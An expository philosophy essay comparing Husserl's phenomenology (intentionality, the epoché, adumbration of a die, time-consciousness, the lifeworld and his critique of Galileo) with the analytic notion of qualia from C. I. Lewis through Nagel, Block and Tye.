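# Husserl's Lifeworld and the Analytic Notion of Qualia

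## What do phenomenologists and analytic philosophers mean by experience?

"Lifeworld" (in German, *Lebenswelt*) is Edmund Husserl's term for the world as people perceive, use and share it before they do any science. Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, a philosophical movement that aims to describe how things appear in experience. "Qualia" (singular "quale") is a term from analytic philosophy for the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee, the look of red or the sting of a cut. Analytic philosophy began in Cambridge with Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore.

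Both terms concern experience as the person who has it knows it, but they seem opposed, because the lifeworld is a public place with cups and tables in it, while qualia, on many accounts, are private properties of a mental state. One question is how the two relate, and whether a philosopher who accepts the lifeworld must also accept qualia. Another concerns solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, or that nobody can know of any mind but their own. Husserl began from first-person experience, so he had to answer the objection that a philosophy that begins there cannot account for other people.

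### Husserl's method

Husserl took a doctorate in mathematics in Vienna in 1883, with a thesis on the calculus of variations, and turned to philosophy after attending the lectures of the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano. He left some 45,000 pages of manuscript, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, but four books matter most here. *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), which he called his "breakthrough", analyses how thoughts and perceptions come to be about things. *Ideas I* (1913) sets out his method and a form of idealism that dismayed many of his early followers. *Cartesian Meditations* (1931, in English 1960) grew out of two lectures at the Sorbonne and contains his reply to the charge of solipsism. Husserl wrote *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology* (1936), the main source for the lifeworld, after the Nazi regime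 took away his right to teach and publish because of his Jewish ancestry.

When someone sees a cup on a table, her seeing is of the cup from the start, not a bare seeing to which the cup is then added. Husserl called this directedness of an experience at an object *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with intending to act. He defined it as the "universal fundamental property of consciousness: to be consciousness of something".

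She can have the same cup in mind in many ways. She can see it, remember it or wish it were full, and these experiences differ in what *Logical Investigations* calls their "quality", a term unrelated to qualia. She can also think of it as the blue cup or as the cup her sister left behind, and these thoughts differ in their "matter". Or she may believe, from the next room, that the cup is on the table, and then walk in and see it there. The belief and the perception concern the same cup and agree about where it is, but the cup itself is present to her only in the perception. Husserl described the belief as empty and the perception as fulfilling it.

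Husserl held that someone who sees a cup sees the cup itself. He thought it absurd to say, as a familiar view does, that she sees it by way of a small image inside her consciousness. Resemblance alone does not make one thing a picture of another. The matches in a matchbox all resemble each other, but none of them depicts its neighbour. A picture works as a picture only for someone who perceives it and takes it as one. She would therefore have to perceive the inner image first, which on this theory would require a further image, and so on without end. Her experience is directed at a cup even if she is hallucinating, since nobody can describe it properly without mentioning a cup. Husserl made exceptions for some sensations, such as pain and dizziness, which he took to be directed at nothing.

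Someone reaching for a cup does not ordinarily wonder whether it exists. Husserl called this unexamined acceptance that the world is there the *natural attitude*, and he included the sciences in it. A chemist who analyses the cup's glaze also takes for granted that the cup and the laboratory exist.

The *epoché* is Husserl's suspension of that acceptance. She goes on seeing the cup, but in describing how it appears to her she makes no use of her belief that it exists. She neither doubts nor denies the belief. The title *Cartesian Meditations* can mislead on this point. Descartes set aside everything he could doubt, kept "I think" as the one certainty, and tried to deduce first God and then the physical world from it. Husserl agreed that our experience of the world could be mistaken (a long stretch of it might turn out to be a "coherent dream"), and that a philosophy in search of secure foundations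 therefore cannot simply assume that the world exists. But he thought Descartes was wrong to treat the self as a "little tag-end of the world" that had survived the doubt and from which one could infer the rest. Husserl wanted to describe the cup exactly as it appears, together with the experience in which it appears.

Under Husserl's epoché, an experience keeps everything it contained before. He insisted that the perception of a table remains "precisely a perception of this table". Even the belief that the table exists remains, but it becomes part of what the philosopher has to describe. Similarly, he wrote in *Ideas I* that when someone looks with pleasure at a blossoming apple tree, the tree keeps every nuance of its loveliness.

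Many readers have nevertheless supposed that the epoché strips something away from experience. *How to do things with brackets* (Overgaard, 2015) cites, among others, Stanley Rosen, who feared that it switches off the value we find in things, and Tyler Burge, who took it to cut perception off from the physical environment, which would leave us only something like patches of colour in the mind to perceive. Overgaard objects to such "purification" readings because phenomenology aims to describe ordinary experience, and it would defeat itself by first altering that experience. The woman at the table both has the experience and describes it, and she suspends judgement only as describer. Overgaard compares this with quotation. Someone who writes that Karen said "Snow is white" makes a claim about Karen, not about snow, but the report still contains Karen's whole claim. Similarly, the describer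 can report that a real cup seems to stand within reach without herself claiming that it does.

Suspension is meant to leave the experience as it was, but it is needed because what we know tends to influence what we report. Overgaard's example is John Searle's 1983 proposal that when you see a yellow station wagon, the content of your experience includes the wagon's causing that very experience. Overgaard finds no such content in his own experience. If Searle meant to describe how things seem to the person looking, he may have included something he knew about how vision works.

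Overgaard seems right about the purpose of the method, but the phrase "leaves everything as it was" needs a small correction. Husserl himself conceded that reflection changes an experience. When we examine our perception of a cup, we are no longer simply absorbed in the cup. He added that this happens in all reflection, including everyday reflection, and that the task is to explicate the earlier experience, not to repeat it. Reflection therefore preserves what the cup appeared as, but changes the person's state of mind as a whole.

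The *transcendental reduction* is the analysis that the epoché makes possible. It examines how subjectivity and the world as experienced are correlated. Husserl thought that one cannot describe the woman's perceiving without describing the cup as she perceives it, or understand what it is for the cup to be perceived, rather than remembered or imagined, without describing the perceiving. The word "transcendental" comes from Kant and signals an inquiry into what makes experience of objects possible. As Overgaard notes, Husserl did not consistently keep the terms "epoché" and "reduction" apart, and in *Cartesian Meditations* he sometimes uses "reduction" for the epoché itself.

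The analysis is meant to explain *constitution*, the process by which an object comes to appear as the object it is, in this case as one lasting cup, good for drinking from, which somebody else could pick up. Husserl did not hold that the woman's mind makes the cup, though the word "constitution" suggests it. A material thing, he wrote in *Ideas I*, is no experience and has "a totally different kind of being". Interpreters have long disagreed about what more his idealism involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some, among them his student Roman Ingarden, took him to derive all being from consciousness. Others hold that on his view only the meaning of the world depends on consciousness. The texts pose difficulties for both readings, because Husserl rejected both the reduction of things to experiences and the idea of a world wholly independent of consciousness.

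The charge of solipsism is based on the same texts. In *Cartesian Meditations* Husserl wrote that the world has "its whole sense and its existential status" from "me myself". The epoché also covers other people, since I know of them only through perceiving their bodies. Husserl admitted that his new science "apparently condemns us to a solipsism", but he promised that this would be a preliminary stage.

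### From "quale" to "what it is like"

"Quale" is Latin in origin, and Brian Keeley traces its use in English back to the nineteenth century. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce applied it broadly. Crane (2000) reports in *The origins of qualia* that Peirce wrote in 1866 of "a peculiar quale to every day and every week".

The technical use of "qualia" comes mainly from *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) by the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis. Lewis distinguished "the given" in experience from the mind's interpretation of it. The woman in the kitchen is interpreting when she takes what is before her to be a cup. The given is the part that stays the same whatever she thinks or wants, and qualia are its recognisable, repeatable qualities, such as one particular look of blue. That look is not the blue of the glaze, because the same glaze can look different in different situations.

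Lewis also held that nobody has knowledge of qualia. Describing a quale already involves interpreting it, so we can only locate it by its relations, for instance as the way a particular glaze looks at noon. He concluded that if one quale in a person's experience were replaced by another, with all the relations intact, nothing in that person's dealings with others would change. Later philosophers call this the possibility of inverted qualia, in which two people use "red" and "green" in perfect agreement, though each sees red things the way the other sees green ones.

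Lewis's qualia were properties of *what appears* to someone. Crane therefore compares them with sense-data, Moore's term from 1910–11 for the things given to the senses, such as the whitish patch one sees on looking at an envelope. Crane thinks it would not be misleading to call Lewis's given a sense-datum and qualia its properties. Most philosophers later gave up sense-data, but the term "qualia" remained in use and came to mean properties of the *experience* instead.

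Crane's *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in the 20th Century* attributes this partly to behaviourism. From the 1920s many psychologists confined themselves to what they could measure in behaviour. In 1932 one of them, E. C. Tolman, called what this left out "raw feels", and left the question of whether they exist to logic, epistemology and metaphysics. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl brought raw feels and qualia into the mind-body debate, where they have remained. Crane calls the resulting idea the "phenomenal residue" conception of consciousness. It treats consciousness as an inexpressible extra, separable from thinking, judging and everything else a mind does. Moore and Husserl, by contrast, had assumed that one cannot discuss consciousness apart from awareness of objects.

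The phrase most people now use comes from Thomas Nagel's article "What is it like to be a bat?" (1974). Nagel proposed that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is "something that it is like to be ...". Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat but nothing it is like to be a cup. Nagel acknowledged that B. A. Farrell (1950) and T. L. S. Sprigge (1971) had had the idea before him. The word "qualia" does not occur in the article, but others soon connected it with Nagel's phrase. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia*, by the second half of the twentieth century the word was largely separate from the theory of sense-data and served as a synonym for the "what-it-is-likeness" of experience.

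### The broad and the narrow sense

In the broad sense, qualia are what it is like to have an experience, which philosophers also call its phenomenal character. Michael Tye (2025), in *Qualia*, gives examples such as running one's fingers over sandpaper and smelling a skunk. Qualia in this sense are hard to deny.

In the narrow sense, qualia are special properties that are supposed to *explain* what experiences are like. They are intrinsic, meaning that an experience has them independently of its relations to anything else. They are also non-representational, meaning that they do not present the world as being a certain way. Ned Block, who believes in them, calls them "mental paint". A painting of a cup shows a cup, but its pigment also has properties of its own, and narrow qualia are meant to be like the pigment. Some definitions are stricter, such as Daniel Dennett's, which adds that qualia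 are private and ineffable.

Tasting coffee illustrates the difference between the broad and narrow senses of "qualia". Suppose a drinker tastes something bitter, hot and slightly burnt, and agrees that someone who had never drunk coffee would not know what it is like. She then accepts qualia in the broad sense. But if asked where the bitterness is, she may say that it is in the coffee, or at least that the coffee is what tastes bitter. On her view, a full description of how the coffee seems to her is also a full description of what tasting it is like, and leaves out no further property of the tasting. She therefore rejects qualia in the narrow sense, without denying anything about how the coffee tastes to her. Neither she nor her opponent doubts that the other is conscious, but her opponent thinks that two people could taste the coffee as having exactly the same features while what it is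 like differed between them, and that a narrow quale would make the difference.

The ambiguity accounts for some odd exchanges. When asked what qualitative states are, Block once borrowed Louis Armstrong's reply to a question about jazz: "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get to know". Tye and Gilbert Harman also consult their experience, but report that visual experience plainly contains no qualia. Crane asks how there can be such extreme disagreement about what is obvious, and attributes much of it to different uses of the word "qualia". This explanation is persuasive, at least for the question of whether qualia exist at all, but it does not settle whether there are any in the narrow sense. Nagel's article does not settle this either because, as Crane points out, its argument relies only on the premise that there is conscious experience.

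### Two meanings of "phenomenology"

The meaning of "phenomenology" has split in a similar way. For Husserl it is a method and the inquiry that uses it, while in analytic writing it is often the felt character itself, as when Tye writes that each mental state of the kind he lists has "some phenomenology". "Geology" likewise means both a science and the rock it studies. In the analytic sense, the phenomenology of drinking coffee is the bitterness and heat as the drinker feels them. A phenomenology of it in Husserl's sense would also have to cover the cup as something to hold, the table it stands on, and the fact that anyone else in the kitchen could have picked it up.

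## How does one object appear through many perspectives?

A viewer can see at most three of a die's six faces at once. Yet she sees a die, not just three squares meeting at a corner. Husserl used this example in *Cartesian Meditations* to explain how one thing can appear through many partial views. He did not number the faces, but numbers make the explanation easier to follow. Suppose the 1 is on top, the 2 faces the viewer and the 3 is on her right.

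### Adumbration and horizon

In *Ideas I* Husserl described walking round a table. The table stays as it is, but his perception of it changes with every step. If he shuts his eyes, the perception stops, and when he opens them he has a new perception of the same table. Its colour also stays the same, though the shade he sees varies with his view. He called each partial appearance of a thing, or of one of its features, an *adumbration* (in German *Abschattung*, a shading).

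According to Husserl, the viewer sees a die before any theory, and does not first receive a series of adumbrations and then assemble a die out of them. She notices only on reflection that its top face, which she takes to be square, looks rather squashed from her chair. If she attends to that face alone, or to the spot in the middle of it, she again finds one thing that looks different from different places. Husserl complained that theories that begin with sensations treat conscious life as a collection of data and then have to find something to hold it together. His own account also gives a role to sensations, which he calls "hyletic data", but the viewer does not see them.

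The hidden faces also belong to what she sees, though not in the way the visible ones do, because she takes the die to have a back. Husserl used the term *horizon* for what a perceiver anticipates in this way, including further sides, features and surroundings. In *Ideas I* he described a core that is really presented, surrounded by a more or less vague horizon. The viewer may not know what mark is on the back of the die, but she takes the back to be a surface with some colour and some texture. Husserl called this "determinable indeterminateness", meaning that the details are open but what kind of details they can be is already settled. The horizon also extends past the die to the table, the room and finally the world, which she remains dimly aware of while she looks at the die.

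On a standard die, opposite faces add up to seven. Someone who sees the 1 on top, the 2 in front and the 3 on the right can therefore expect a 6 underneath, a 5 at the back and a 4 on the left. Some of her expectations are more basic than others. If she stopped expecting the die to have a back at all, she would no longer take herself to be seeing a solid object. But only someone who knows dice would expect a 5 there, and a small child would expect a back without expecting any particular number on it.

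Someone looking at a die may see it as having a 5 at the back or may merely work this out, and the boundary between what she perceives and what she knows about dice is not sharp. A person who has just learned that opposite faces add up to seven might well do the subtraction. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husserl held in his later work that earlier experiences leave traces which shape what we expect from later ones. A person who has played with dice for years may simply be surprised by a wrong number, without having calculated the right one. Husserl's example largely avoids this difficulty because the faces in it have no numbers.

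### Fulfilment and disappointment

Now she gives the die a half turn on the table without tipping it. The 1 stays on top, while the 2 moves to the back and the 3 to the left. The 5 is now at the front and the 4 on her right. Her expectations were empty, in Husserl's sense, and what she now sees fulfils them, much as seeing the cup in the kitchen fulfils the belief that it is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husserl understood fulfilment as the coincidence of what someone meant with what she is given. This is different from a feeling of certainty. Her expectation is fulfilled because she took there to be a 5 and now sees it.

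She has also lost sight of the 2 and the 3. Husserl remarked that what was clear becomes unclear again as one moves on, so she cannot collect the faces one by one until she has all six before her. She can close her hand round the die and touch all six at once, but touch has perspectives too. She cannot feel the die's colour and, unless she is practised, she cannot tell much about its spots. Even a face she has seen clearly may look different when she bends closer and finds, say, that the spots are drilled rather than painted. Husserl thought that this could go on without end. Perception of a thing is therefore always "inadequate", in the sense that it can improve but never be complete, even when it is neither false nor poor.

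Suppose instead that the face turns out to be blank when it comes into view. She expected five spots, but most of her other expectations are met. The die has a back, which is flat, square and as white as the other faces. She therefore goes on seeing the same object, now as a misprinted die or perhaps a trick one. Husserl allowed for this case when he wrote that further perception may bring "determination as otherwise".

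The blank face changes what she expects next, since she can no longer count on the 4 or the 6. It also changes how she understands what she saw before, because the die that looked ordinary turns out to have been faulty all along. Husserl observed in *Ideas I* that later experience can remodel the objects of earlier experience in this way. For this to happen, she must take both views to be of one object. If she thought somebody had swapped the die while she blinked, the blank face would give her no reason to revise her view of the first die.

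Worse disappointments are possible. The "die" could be a bent piece of card with nothing behind its three printed squares, or she could reach for it and find nothing there. But people discover such mistakes through further experience, which they have to trust at least for the moment. She learns that the die is only card by looking behind it. This does not refute a sceptic who suspects that all experience is a dream, and Husserl did not claim that it did. In *Ideas I* he held that one *can* doubt the existence of the world, but that nobody has a reason strong enough to outweigh the massive agreement among our experiences.

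### The body and its "here"

The description so far has used words such as "front", "back" and "right", but a die has no front of its own. The 2 is in front for the woman in this chair and at the back for somebody across the table. Husserl wrote that every near or far appearance of the die refers to an "absolute Here" in the perceiver's body, even if she pays no attention to it. *Ideas II*, published after his death, puts the point more plainly in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "The 'far' is far from me, from my body". On this account the body is an odd sort of thing, because she can walk away from the die but not from her body, which is always "here".

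She can also look at her body as one object among others, as when she examines a scratch on her hand. Husserl called the body as one lives and acts in it *Leib*, and the body as a physical thing *Körper*. She experiences her body in both ways when one hand touches the other. Her left hand feels the surface of her right, as it might feel the surface of the table, but the right hand also feels the touch, and the hands can change roles.

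Her body gives her a place to look from and also lets her change what she sees by moving. According to Husserl, the horizon includes perceptions that we could have "if we turned our eyes that way instead of this", or if we took a step to one side. So for the woman at the table, the hidden 5 is also something she would see if she went round to the other side. If she leans to the right, the face with the 3 looks wider and the face with the 2 looks narrower. Appearances vary with movement in a regular pattern (*if I move this way, it will look that way*), which she knows through long practice but cannot state.

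The pattern also helps her tell her own movements from those of the die. If the face with the 2 narrows as she leans, she takes the die to be still, but if it narrows while she keeps still, she sees the die turn. The visible change may be identical in both cases, so she needs some sense of whether she has moved. Husserl called the felt movements of one's eyes, head and limbs "kinaesthetic sensations".

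Poellner, in *Consciousness in the World*, attributes to Husserl a much stronger view, that a subject must have a body and be able to move itself to perceive a world. One might object that people with severe paralysis still perceive the world. A possible answer draws on *Introduction to Husserl's Phenomenology*, in which Jan Patočka, a Czech philosopher and student of Husserl's, distinguishes being unable to do something from having no capacity to act at all. Someone who cannot walk round the table may still move her eyes, and she understands what it would be to look from the other side. This answer covers nearly everyone, but not an imaginary creature that has never been able to move any part of itself and watches dice turn in front of it. Such a creature would have trouble telling its own motion from that of the dice, but the examples of the die and the table do not settle whether it would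 perceive a world.

### How time holds the sides together

Turning the die takes a second or so. If the viewer were aware at each instant only of what was visible then, she would have a succession of views but no experience of one die turning. Husserl's best-known example of the problem is a melody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with three tones, C, D and E. When E sounds, C and D are over, yet the listener hears E as the third of three tones. If C and D had dropped out of her consciousness, she would hear E on its own, and if they had remained fully present, she would hear something like a chord.

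Husserl distinguished three aspects of the listener's awareness at any moment. The *primal impression* is her awareness of the tone sounding now, which is E. *Retention* is her awareness of what has just passed. She retains D as she heard it, with C already receding behind it, so the tones keep their order as they recede. *Protention* is her awareness of what is about to come, and it can be quite indefinite. If the pianist hits a wrong note next, the listener is startled even if she had made no prediction. None of the three occurs alone. Thompson and Zahavi, in *Philosophical Issues*, describe the present in Husserl's view as having breadth rather than being an instantaneous flash.

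Retention differs from ordinary memory. When the listener recalls a concert from last summer, she performs a new act that brings back something long gone, whereas she retains C and D without doing anything. Protention likewise differs from looking forward to tonight's concert. These contrasts are convincing, but Husserl went further and held that she still *hears* C and D while E sounds, since she hears a succession and does not merely remember one. She does seem to hear E as following D, but this does not obviously imply that she hears D in the same sense as she hears E. Husserl himself said that C and D appear differently from E, as tones that have been.

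Perceiving a turning die has the same structure. As the 2 and the 3 turn out of view, the viewer retains them and already anticipates the 5, so a blank face surprises her much as a wrong note surprises the listener. However, when E sounds, C no longer exists, whereas the 2 is still there on the far side of the die. The faces exist together, and only her views of them come one after another. Husserl therefore distinguished the time of the die from the time of perceiving it. The die may last for decades without changing, while the perceiving consists of appearances that are always passing.

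### The thing itself and not a picture of it

Husserl held that the woman sees the die itself, though someone could accept everything so far and conclude that she sees only appearances of it. His main argument against that conclusion was the regress already described, in which every inner picture would need a further one. In a manuscript that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that the perceiver is not "a tiny man in a box" who looks at pictures and occasionally steps outside to compare them with the originals. The comparison adds a second difficulty. If the man can step out and look at the originals, he does not need the pictures, and if he can't, he has no way of knowing that they are pictures of anything.

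Some philosophers of Husserl's time had given up inner pictures and spoke instead of inner signs, which do not have to resemble what they stand for. Husserl thought this theory just as absurd. A sign, like a picture, works only for someone who notices it and takes it to stand for something else, but in ordinary perception we do not look at something else first in order to see the object.

When the woman sees the die from the front, she sees the die itself, just as someone who touches the edge of a table touches the table. An adumbration is therefore not a small picture of the die. If she turns over a photograph of a die, she finds the back of a piece of paper, whereas if she turns over the die, she finds a 6.

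The regress argument works only against theories on which the perceiver must be aware of something inside her before she can be aware of the die. It does not refute the claim that states of her brain, of which she is not aware, carry information about the die. Poellner points out that Husserl need not deny that such states can count as representations in some useful sense.

Scholars also disagree about whether Husserl's own account still contains an intermediary. In *Ideas I* he introduced the *noema*, the object as it is intended in an experience, here the die as seen from this chair. Dagfinn Føllesdal proposed in 1969 that a noema is an abstract meaning through which an experience is directed at its object. Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond take it to be the object itself, considered just as it appears. The argument against pictures does not rule out Føllesdal's reading, because on that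 reading nobody perceives the meaning, so no regress begins. But his reading does make the woman's relation to the die in a sense indirect, and Poellner opposes it because he thinks Husserl took perception to be direct.

Kant held that we perceive only appearances, which do not inform us about the intrinsic nature of things in themselves. Husserl thought it made no sense to say that we perceive anything other than things in themselves. Matt Bower's *Another Look at Husserl's Treatment of the Thing in Itself* argues that Husserl's account does not live up to this claim. The doubt is understandable, since on Husserl's own view there is always more to the die than anyone has seen. His defenders can reply that the unseen part is more of the same kind, such as another face or a finer texture, which someone could go and look at, whereas Kant's thing in itself would stay out of reach however long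 one looked. This reply works if "the die in itself" means the die as opposed to a stand-in. If it means the die as it is apart from any possible experience, Husserl did not show that we perceive it, and he denied that the phrase made sense.

### Whether God would need a perspective

In *Ideas I*, Husserl argued that even God could perceive a physical thing only from some perspective. He called it a mistake of principle to think that God sees things as they are while human beings see only appearances. Unlike a thing, he held, a feeling has no sides. Someone who attends to her own anger may describe it wrongly, but she does not see it from the left or from too far away. If God perceived the die in that way, completely and from no particular place, it would be present to God as an experience is present to the person who has it. Husserl inferred that the die would then be one of God's experiences.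 But a die is a thing in space, not an experience. He concluded that even God could perceive it only through adumbrations, and could no more change this than make it false that 1 + 2 = 3.

The doubtful step in Husserl's argument is the inference that anything that appears without perspective must be part of the perceiver's own experience. Husserl thought there were only two ways of being perceived, one for things and one for experiences. A theologian might suppose that God has a third, but it is hard to describe one. If God saw the die from all sides at once, God would have many perspectives rather than none. If God simply knew every fact about the die, that would be knowledge, and Husserl's claim is only about perception. Understood this way, the claim is plausible, although part of its plausibility may come from what we mean by "perceive".

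Husserl denied that perspective is a quirk of spatial things or an accident of "our human constitution". Our constitution does affect much of how a die looks, such as how small a spot we can make out. But straight lines from any point outside an opaque cube can reach no more than three of its faces, whether or not there is an eye at that point. The die *appears* from there only if there is a perceiver. Perspective is therefore best understood as a relation between a thing in space and a perceiver who also has a place in it. It belongs to neither alone, much as the distance from London to Paris doesn't belong to either city alone.

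Husserl goes further in *Ideas II*, arguing that if God is to see the same things as we do, God's sensory appearances must be exchangeable with ours, and God would therefore need a body (quoted in Jewish Philosophy Place, *God Would Have to Have a Body Edmund Husserl Ideas II*, 2014).

### Perspective and privacy

If appearances are exchangeable in this way, they are not private in the way a headache is, since nobody can feel another person's headache by taking that person's seat. Suppose a friend sits diagonally across the table from the woman. She sees the 1, the 2 and the 3, while he sees the 1 and the two faces she anticipates at the back, the 5 and the 4. If they swap chairs and leave the die alone, each sees the faces that the other saw. Her perspective was hers only in the sense that she was sitting there.

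Husserl noted that the tone of a violin also sounds different from different distances, and different again through the closed doors of the concert hall. On his view, no single way of appearing gives the tone absolutely, and we say that someone in a good seat hears how it "really" sounds because our practical interests lead us to prefer that way of hearing it. Anybody who goes out into the corridor can hear the muffled version. In *Ideas I* he generalised the point, claiming that whatever one subject can know of the real world, any other must in principle be able to know. He granted that we may never be in touch with minds on distant stars, and admitted that he could not yet justify the principle in detail.

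Husserl's own vocabulary complicates this, however, because he also wrote that an adumbration is an experience and not something spatial, so the adumbration of a triangle has no shape. If so, the friend cannot take over the woman's adumbrations, since he cannot have her experiences. But a few pages later Husserl remarked that "ways of appearing" can refer either to ways of experiencing a thing or to something correlated with them on the side of the thing. In the second sense, the way the die appears from the woman's chair is available to anyone who sits there, including the friend, even though he cannot have her experience of seeing it.

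Poellner stresses the difference between the properties of an experience and the properties that an object appears to have, such as the red of a tomato's surface. Following the philosopher Michael Martin, he notes that much talk of "what it is like" equivocates between them. That the die shows a 2 and a 3 from the woman's chair is a fact about how the die appears, and it is not private. Her friend could still sit in the same chair, see the same faces, and have an experience that feels different from hers, as believers in inverted qualia suppose. But those believers would need a separate argument, because this difference in feeling does not follow from the fact that each person sees the die from somewhere.

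## What is the lifeworld, and where does it place colours and sounds?

Both people at the table would call the die white. A physicist might explain that its surface reflects all visible wavelengths about equally, and might add that the whiteness exists only in their minds. Husserl accepted that kind of explanation but regarded the added claim as bad philosophy rather than physics. "It is not always natural science that speaks when natural scientists are speaking", he wrote in *Ideas I*. His reasons depend on what he meant by the lifeworld and on a history of how physics came to seem to contradict it.

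### The world before science

Husserl died before finishing *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology* (English translation 1970). As Moran reports in *Husserl's Crisis of the European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, the first two of five planned parts appeared in a Belgrade journal in January 1937. The long discussion of the lifeworld is in the third part, which was not published until 1954. Husserl had used the word since about 1917, and he drew on the positivist Richard Avenarius, who had described the world as something people find before they theorise about it.

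Dodd (2015), in *Lifeworld and science*, calls the lifeworld a "concrete whole", and a fruit stall illustrates how much it includes. The trader's oranges are round, bright and heavy, and she can tell which are ripe by pressing them. They are there to be sold and eaten. Her scales and coins belong to practices much older than she is. The same orange can be heavy for a child but light for her, and look dull under the awning but bright in the sun. Her customer can pick up, complain about and take home the same oranges she sells. The lifeworld is therefore shared, although much of it is also relative to whoever is living in it.

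"Relative" does not mean private here. The trader can see that the bag is heavy for the child by watching him carry it. Her statements are also relative to a purpose. Husserl pointed out that a market trader has no use for the precision of a laboratory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a kilogram of oranges, which nobody needs to weigh in micrograms. Husserl called such truths "situational". Scientists, by contrast, aim at truths with "a certain 'final validity'", as he put it in an extract in New Learning Online's *Husserl on the Task of Science, in and of the Lifeworld*. But he counted science as one human practice among others, and scientists also take part in everyday ones.

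### Perception and culture

Husserl's lifeworld includes both an orange's colour, which is there for anyone with normal sight who looks at it, and its price, which is there only for people who use money. David Carr, who translated the *Crisis* into English, objected in a 1970 article that this conflates two concepts. The world of perception consists of bodies in space and time, with their sensed qualities. The cultural world also contains tools, institutions, languages and traditions, which differ between peoples and change over the centuries.

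Carr's distinction matters for Husserl's claim that science rests on the lifeworld, because science is itself part of culture. Thermometers hang in kitchens, and people with no medical training say that viruses cause colds. Husserl accepted that the lifeworld gradually absorbs some scientific results, and a lifeworld that includes these results does not simply come before science. The perceived world is a better candidate for what science rests on, since people in any culture need to see a thermometer to read it. But a perceived world without culture would contain no laboratories or scientific traditions, and Husserl thought that scientists depend on those too.

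Husserl could reply that perception and culture are layers of one world, with the cultural layer depending on the perceptual one. Someone who has never heard of money can still see a coin, but nobody could pay with a coin that nobody could perceive. The trader still sees oranges for sale, rather than first seeing coloured spheres and then adding a use. A philosopher reaches the merely perceived orange by disregarding its use. This reply makes the lifeworld coherent, but Carr's complaint about Husserl's usage remains fair, because Husserl often switched between the two senses without saying so. The discussion of colours and sounds mainly concerns the perceived world.

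### How Galileo measured colours and tones

In §9 of the *Crisis*, Husserl asked how educated people came to believe that perceived things are not really coloured, and traced the belief to Galileo. Moran (2012), in *Galileo's revolution and the origins of modern science*, cautions that Husserl was not a trained historian of science. For example, Husserl wrote almost nothing about Galileo's telescope. He was trying to reconstruct an assumption behind the new physics, and his analysis of it may be right even if his historical account lacks detail.

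The reconstruction begins with shapes. No plank in a workshop is perfectly straight, but a carpenter can plane it straighter, and straighter still, so she can conceive of a perfect straightness that her planks approach and never reach. Husserl called ideals of this kind "limit-shapes". On his account, geometry began when people turned from making planks straighter to studying the limit-shapes themselves. This step, which he called *idealisation*, brought exactness. Anyone who follows the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles gets the same result, whereas no two measurements of a triangular field agree exactly. Geometry still applies to the field, and a surveyor who treats it as a triangle can calculate the length of a side without walking along it.

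Colours, tones, warmth and smells cannot be treated this way. Husserl called them *plena*, from the Latin for "full", because they fill out shapes, as red fills the surface of an apple. They come in degrees, since one apple can be redder than another and one bath hotter. But nobody can lay a unit of redness against an apple and count how many times it fits, as the carpenter does with a ruler and a plank. Nor can a bather who moves from a warm bath to a hot one tell by feeling that the second is one and a half times as warm. Husserl concluded that plena have no geometry of their own, as shapes do.

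One can still measure plena indirectly. People had known since antiquity that the tone of a string varies with its length. At the same tension, halving the string raises its tone by an octave, and shortening it to two-thirds raises it by a fifth. Likewise, the liquid in a thermometer rises as the bath gets hotter. In both cases people measure a length, and they can use it as an index of the tone or the warmth because it varies with them. Later physicists found more informative correlates, such as the frequency of the string's vibration, the motion of molecules and the wavelengths of light.

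According to Husserl, Galileo generalised from a few such cases to the whole of nature. He assumed that every change in a sensed quality has an exact counterpart in shapes and motions, so that mathematics could describe everything, at least indirectly. Husserl called this a remarkable hypothesis, and said it remains one however often it succeeds, though people have grown so used to it that they no longer notice that it is a hypothesis.

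Husserl criticises the next step, when people began to "take for true being what is actually a method". If only the measurable is real, the string's length and vibration are real but its tone is not. Since people plainly hear tones, philosophers placed them in the mind. Galileo had already come close to this view in *The Assayer* (1623), where he compared heat to tickling. A feather drawn across the skin tickles, but the tickling is not in the feather. He argued that tastes, smells and colours are likewise mere names as far as the object is concerned, and that without ears, tongues and noses, shapes, numbers and motions would remain but smells, tastes and sounds would not.

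Husserl was right that the difficulty of measuring colours does not show that things lack them, just as a kitchen scale's failure to register an orange's colour does not show that the orange has none. Galileo's successors have a better argument. A vibrating string moves the air, which moves the eardrum, so an additional tone in the string would seem to contribute nothing. Husserl would have denied that the tone is an addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that perception and physics present the same world in two ways, so the musician's string is also the physicist's. This answers the argument only if the physicist's description of the string is true but incomplete. A physicalist, who holds that everything is physical, would dispute that it is incomplete.

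### "Data of sense"

In a note in §9 that connects this history with the debate over qualia, Husserl complained that psychologists since Locke had quietly replaced the sensed qualities of bodies with "data of sense". We perceive colours, smells, warmth and heaviness as belonging to bodies. Psychologists, he thought, had used the same words for items in the mind, and then declared that these items are what is immediately given to us. They left bodies with only the properties that physics describes mathematically. Husserl proposed instead to speak of colours, smells and the like as qualities of bodies, since that is how we experience them.

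Suppose a woman sees a red apple. According to the tradition Husserl attacked, the apple's surface reflects light in a certain way, and the red she is immediately aware of is a datum in her mind. For Husserl, the red belongs to the apple as she experiences it, as does the apple's roundness. Qualia in the narrow sense would instead be properties of her *seeing* the apple. Husserl's note does not mention such properties, but it is compatible with qualia in the broad sense, because it does not deny that there is something it is like for her to see red.

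The words "as she experiences it" limit the claim, because Husserl was not saying that the apple would be red in a universe that nobody could perceive. For him, the red still belongs to the apple as she experiences it, just as the stalk does, and is not a property of her experience.

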